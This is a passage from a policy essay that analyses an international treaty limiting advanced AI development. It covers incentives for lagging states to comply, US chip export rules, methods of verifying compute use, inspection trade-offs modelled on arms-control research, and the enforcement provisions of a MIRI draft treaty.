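Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying in the treaty is worth 40 to a lagging state, a successful breach is worth 100 and a failed one is worth nothing. If a breach has a 45 per cent chance of success, it is worth 45 on average, so the state will cheat unless the leader offers it something.

The leader has two tools it could share with the lagging state. One designs drugs, which would improve the state's hospitals and earn it some export income. The other writes and checks software, which would help almost every industry as well as the state's cyber defences. The coding tool would do more to narrow the gap with the leader, but the state's engineers could also use it on a covert project.

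| What the leader shares | Value of staying | Chance that a breach succeeds | Value of a breach | The state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 45% | 45 | Cheat |
| Drug-discovery tool, hosted | 47 | 45% | 45 | Stay |
| Coding tool, downloaded | 55 | 65% | 65 | Cheat |
| Coding tool, hosted | 52 | 49% | 49 | Stay |

The downloaded coding tool is the worst offer despite bringing the largest benefit, because it adds 15 to the value of staying and 20 to the value of cheating. It would keep the state in the treaty only if it raised the chance of a successful breach to no more than 55 per cent. That may well be realistic for the simpler coding assistants that a strict treaty would permit, since their measured effect on skilled developers has been small. A coding agent that can run experiments by itself would be much riskier to share.

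The table assumes that a state loses a shared tool when it breaks the treaty, which is reasonable for hosted tools but not for downloads. If the state could download the drug-discovery tool, it would keep the extra 7 whatever it did. Staying would be worth 47 and cheating 52, so the gift would have no effect on its choice. (The same correction would make the downloaded coding tool an even worse offer.)

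The state must also expect to keep the benefit if it complies. If it thought the leader might cut off the drug-discovery tool during an unrelated dispute, it might value hosted access at only 4. Staying would then be worth 44, and the state would cheat.

An international agency could reduce this fear by hosting the tools and cutting off a member only after finding a violation. The IAEA does something similar with reactor fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve in Kazakhstan for countries that obey the inspection rules but cannot buy fuel on the market. An AI agency would have a harder job because stored uranium stays useful for years, while an AI tool needs regular updates from the company that built it.

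### American chip rules and the case for denial

Current American policy is mostly to withhold technology. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were unavailable in China in January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues. Chips have been a partial exception since 15 January 2026, when the United States began to consider some sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip that may qualify.

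The conditions look a little like trading chips for inspection. According to the Federal Register, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the combined performance of the exported chips may not exceed half that of the chips sold to American customers. The rule also bars military users. But these checks mostly concern the chips and the customers, and do not show whether a permitted customer is training a general agent.

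The United States tightened its other controls later in the year. Guidance in May confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even those outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, announced a further rule on 15 November, which took effect four days later. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on chip exports.

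Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new American export rule. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because somebody might pass them on, but exempts many sales to American-owned companies there. Local firms will find chips harder to get than their American competitors do, which could make a Chinese offer of shared technology more appealing.

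The November rule restricts remote access, one of the more reversible ways to share compute. A provider outside China can cut off a customer's access, but chips in a Chinese data centre are hard to recover. This reversibility is useful only to a government that wants to make a conditional offer, and the United States is trying to slow Chinese AI whether or not China accepts limits on it. If the United States wanted to trade compute for compliance with a treaty, licensed remote access would be a natural place to start.

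Dodge and Hochberg oppose such an offer. They want strict controls on cloud access, the movement of skilled people, and chips, chipmaking machines and designs, most of which come from Western countries and their allies. They doubt that inspectors could tell peaceful AI from military AI, since the same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help with protein design. This objection is weaker for a drug-discovery tool than for a general model, although software that looks for medicines can also help to find poisons.

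Denial has an advantage over sharing because it works even on a government that signed the treaty intending to cheat. In the example above, suppose refusing all chips and tools lowered the value of staying from 40 to 30 but also cut the chance of a successful breach from 45 to 25 per cent. The state would be worse off but would still comply. Denial may also be easier for AI than it was for nuclear technology. Miller cites research showing that countries with fairly modest skills could build uranium centrifuges by themselves, and that most of those that did escaped detection. By contrast, Scher estimates that only about three factories make the main processors for all the world's AI chips.

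However, the controls don't fully block access. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. A state that already gets nothing from the leader also has little to lose if the leader punishes it, whereas a country with foreign reactors can lose its fuel.

Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect the higher figure only with much stricter enforcement. If that is right, withholding the supplies would not be enough to support a treaty meant to last decades. If the United States wanted to trade chips for inspection, it would get better terms by offering while China still needed the chips.

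## Can inspection and penalties outweigh the temptation to cheat?

Trading chips for inspection makes sense only if inspectors can recognise a breach and somebody then penalises the offender. Breaches of a tool-only treaty would be unusually hard to recognise, because permitted tools and banned agents can use the same chips, data centres and engineers.

Inspectors could enforce a simple limit on compute without knowing what a model was for. But some tools may also need large training runs, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body approve runs above the limit for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Inspectors could not tell from the size of such a run whether it was legal, so they would have to examine the code and training data, which companies and armies particularly want to keep secret.

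Checking what finished models do is harder still, and Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that it might become impossible if AI kept improving before a treaty began. Inspectors enforcing a cap would have to check whether countries were doing banned AI research with the agents they had kept.

### What inspectors could use

The general approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is to find the chips first and then establish that known data centres are not doing large training runs. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart considered needed years of research, but they thought visits to data centres could often replace the missing technology.

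The MIRI draft relies at first on visits by inspectors. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and keep them at sites that inspectors could monitor. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve medium-sized training runs in writing, after the developer supplied its code and data.

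The table combines the two documents' judgements about the main methods.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres, with visits | Where most of the chips are | Available now |
| Chip counts from factories and sales records | Whether a country has declared all its chips | Largely available now, because few factories make advanced chips |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips are unsuited to large training runs | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
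| Repeating a sample of declared work | That a developer ran what it declared | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Guarantees built into the hardware | What a chip has run, or that it will refuse banned work | Months for weak versions, two to five years for strong ones |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether hidden sites or research exist | Available now, but depends on people coming forward |

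Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s from their size, heat and electricity use. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000. Such a site could exceed the draft's training limit within weeks, but even on their fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, it would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors might therefore miss a small breach at a single site, but a site that could quickly train a leading agent would be much easier to find. Uncounted chips across a whole country are more worrying, since China would have tens of thousands of them even under the AI Futures Project's hopeful estimate for chip tracking.

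A covert project also needs people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers. Their draft would let inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they work, and require members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Under a tool-only treaty, a researcher's employment would be weaker evidence of cheating, because people could still hold ordinary jobs training large models for permitted purposes.

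Governments could combine these methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20, in six layers that each cover the whole task, and lists the remaining research problems. It emphasizes checks that would keep company and state secrets confidential.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Secrecy has blocked many earlier treaties. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why rivals agree to so few limits on arms, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere. But inspectors also see other things, and a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may show how to attack it.

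A treaty therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the treaty. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. If the cost of a covert project is left out, Coe and Vaynman's condition for enough inspection is

[λ + (1 − λ) × τ] × S ≥ λ × G.

Here λ is the chance that the covert project succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes it. S is the most the treaty can offer the state beyond what it would have after being caught, and G is how much better off it would be if it succeeded than if it were caught. The treaty ends if the project succeeds or is exposed, so the left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. With illustrative values of 10 per cent for λ, 20 for S and 100 for G, inspectors would need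 at least a 44 per cent chance of exposing the project in each period.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it still refused inspection that close and went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam's personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of banned weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

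Better methods can sometimes make inspection acceptable. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not allow Soviet inspectors the same freedom in its own factories. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and Vaynman argues in a later book that the uncertainty such changes create can make arms control possible. An AI equivalent of the sensor would confirm that a training run was legal without revealing the code.

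*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology is used. Peaceful and military nuclear work look much alike, but states have accepted close inspection because inspectors at a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems also resemble their civilian counterparts, but they are tied to many other activities, and governments have agreed to hardly any limits on them. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong with this second group. A limit on compute would avoid part of the problem, because the largest data centres are few and easy to recognise. Under a tool-only treaty, the problem would return whenever inspectors had to judge what a model was for.

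### Does inspection cost the leader or the lagging state more?

The leading state has more technology worth stealing. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would both receive everything the treaty's technical body learned, so China could see the code of many permitted American tools. The United States might lose part of its lead, but the sharing would also help China catch up legally, which would weaken its reason to cheat.

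Losing the same number of data centres would hurt a lagging state more than the leader. If the lagging state had ten large data centres and the leader had 70, losing five would halve the lagging state's capacity but cut the leader's by only 7 per cent. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips into fewer sites, partly because that would make the chips easier to disable. Even routine inspections could help an attacker. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that inspectors counting chips might also learn about a site's security systems, and that some hardware-based checks could avoid this.

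Inspectors could also discover that a state was weaker than its rivals or allies believed. Britain resisted inspection between the world wars for this reason. The head of its navy ministry worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be more dangerous for closed states, where less is already public and the armed forces may run the inspected sites. That describes China better than the United States. Overall, inspection would probably harm a lagging state more, because it could lose its ability to respond to a breakout. The leader could lose valuable methods and still have most of the chips.

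The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites, though its drafters admit that unequal treatment might look unfair. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could succeed even with an imperfect balance between transparency and security. If fear of losing control halved G in the example, inspectors would need only a 17 per cent chance of exposing a project. A government that didn't share that fear would still need to be inspected more closely, which it would be most likely to refuse.

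### Limits built into the chips

Under a treaty that relied on inspection alone, a defecting state could expel the inspectors and immediately start training on its existing chips. If the chips themselves blocked banned work, the state would first have to replace them or overcome the restriction, which would give other governments longer to react.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had done or enforce agreed rules, and a protective casing would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards secure controls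 on chips.

These limits could also make inspection more acceptable. Suppose they halved a covert project's chance of success in each period in the example above, from 10 to 5 per cent. Inspectors would then need only a 21 per cent chance of exposing it, so they could examine fewer of the state's secrets.

But restrictions on everyone's chips would also slow the leader's response. If both sides lost three months, the response window in Gan's model would stay the same. The treaty would gain time only if it lifted the restrictions on the leader's chips after a proven breach, or if governments had a response that did not depend on AI. Older chips built without the restrictions would also be unaffected.

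Neither government is likely to trust a lock that the other designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides design it jointly, or that each device have two processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip will work. They would also test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty device if 1,000 were faulty, and a 95 per cent chance if 3,000 were.

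### Penalties in the MIRI draft

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. An executive council could then order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A government taking them would have to explain its reasons publicly, try to limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. It could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow another government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

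The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A lagging state that wanted only parity could therefore face the same response as one that wanted to dominate the world.

At first, the council would have only two members, the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Under the current draft, either could block a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself, so the council's penalties would work mainly against other countries. If China cheated, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence and its own sanctions or force, and attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous.

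Countries that refused to join could also face attack if they tried to build superintelligence. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues say members could end this too. A member leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The drafters admit that enforcing this would be difficult, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

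### States with less to lose

Being cut off from chips would be a serious threat to most countries, because they could not make their own. A small country that stayed out to keep its options open would struggle to build either a general agent or many of the permitted tools. This is the best reason to expect that lagging states would join even if they disliked the terms.

China already faces restrictions on chips and makes some of its own, so the threat would have less effect there. Suppose S in the example were 12 instead of 20, because the treaty gave China little that the leader could withdraw. Inspectors would then need an 81 per cent chance of exposing a covert project in each period, up from 44 per cent. Hardware limits that halved the project's chance of success would lower the required chance of exposure to 39 per cent.

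A treaty could restore some of the leader's influence by giving China more to lose. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would normally approve chip sales between members, while sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's agreement. If the United States allowed the chip sales, China would gain a supply it could not easily replace. But the draft does not require anyone to sell, so the United States could keep its current restrictions after China joined.

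Stopping chip sales would also take effect slowly. If chips lasted five years and a country had equal numbers of every age, it would lose only a fifth of them in the first year. A covert project that needed a few months could finish well before the shortage became serious.

### Who decides that a state has cheated?

Penalties deter cheating only if states that comply can expect to avoid them. Suppose a penalty reduces a state's payoff by 40, and a state that cheats has a 60 per cent chance of suffering it. If complying states were never punished, cheating would add 24 to a state's expected loss from penalties. If they had a 10 per cent chance of wrongful punishment, cheating would add only 20, and if they had a 50 per cent chance, only 4. Coe and Vaynman also note that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain.

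Under the MIRI draft, a single government could decide that the evidence against another country was credible and attack before the council had reviewed the case. The United States and China would be best placed to do so, and each could veto a later finding that its own attack had been unjustified. A lagging state could reasonably see this arrangement as domination by the leader, or by both powers together. Harsher penalties would strengthen that fear along with the deterrent. They might also make an innocent government more secretive, as happened in Iraq.

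*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the plan, spreads power more widely. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority can approve a surprise inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. But individual governments could still use force before the council had reviewed their reasons.

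A neutral body could instead inspect each state and report only whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security, but both sides would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that no spy agency had infiltrated them. The treaty could also forbid the use of force until that body had confirmed a breach. This would make lagging states safer from false accusations, but a government that had trained a banned agent could use the delay to copy it to other data centres.
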